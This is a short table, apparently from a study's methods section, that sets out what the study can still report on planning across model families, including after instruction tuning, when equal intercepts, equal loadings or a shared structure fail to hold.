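| What fails | What the study can still report |
|---|---|
| Equal intercepts | How much planning changes within each family, such as after instruction tuning, if the intercept stays the same before and after |
| Equal loadings | The direction of change within each family, on the same condition, but not which family changed more |
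| The same structure | Results for each measure and family separately, with no overall planning score |
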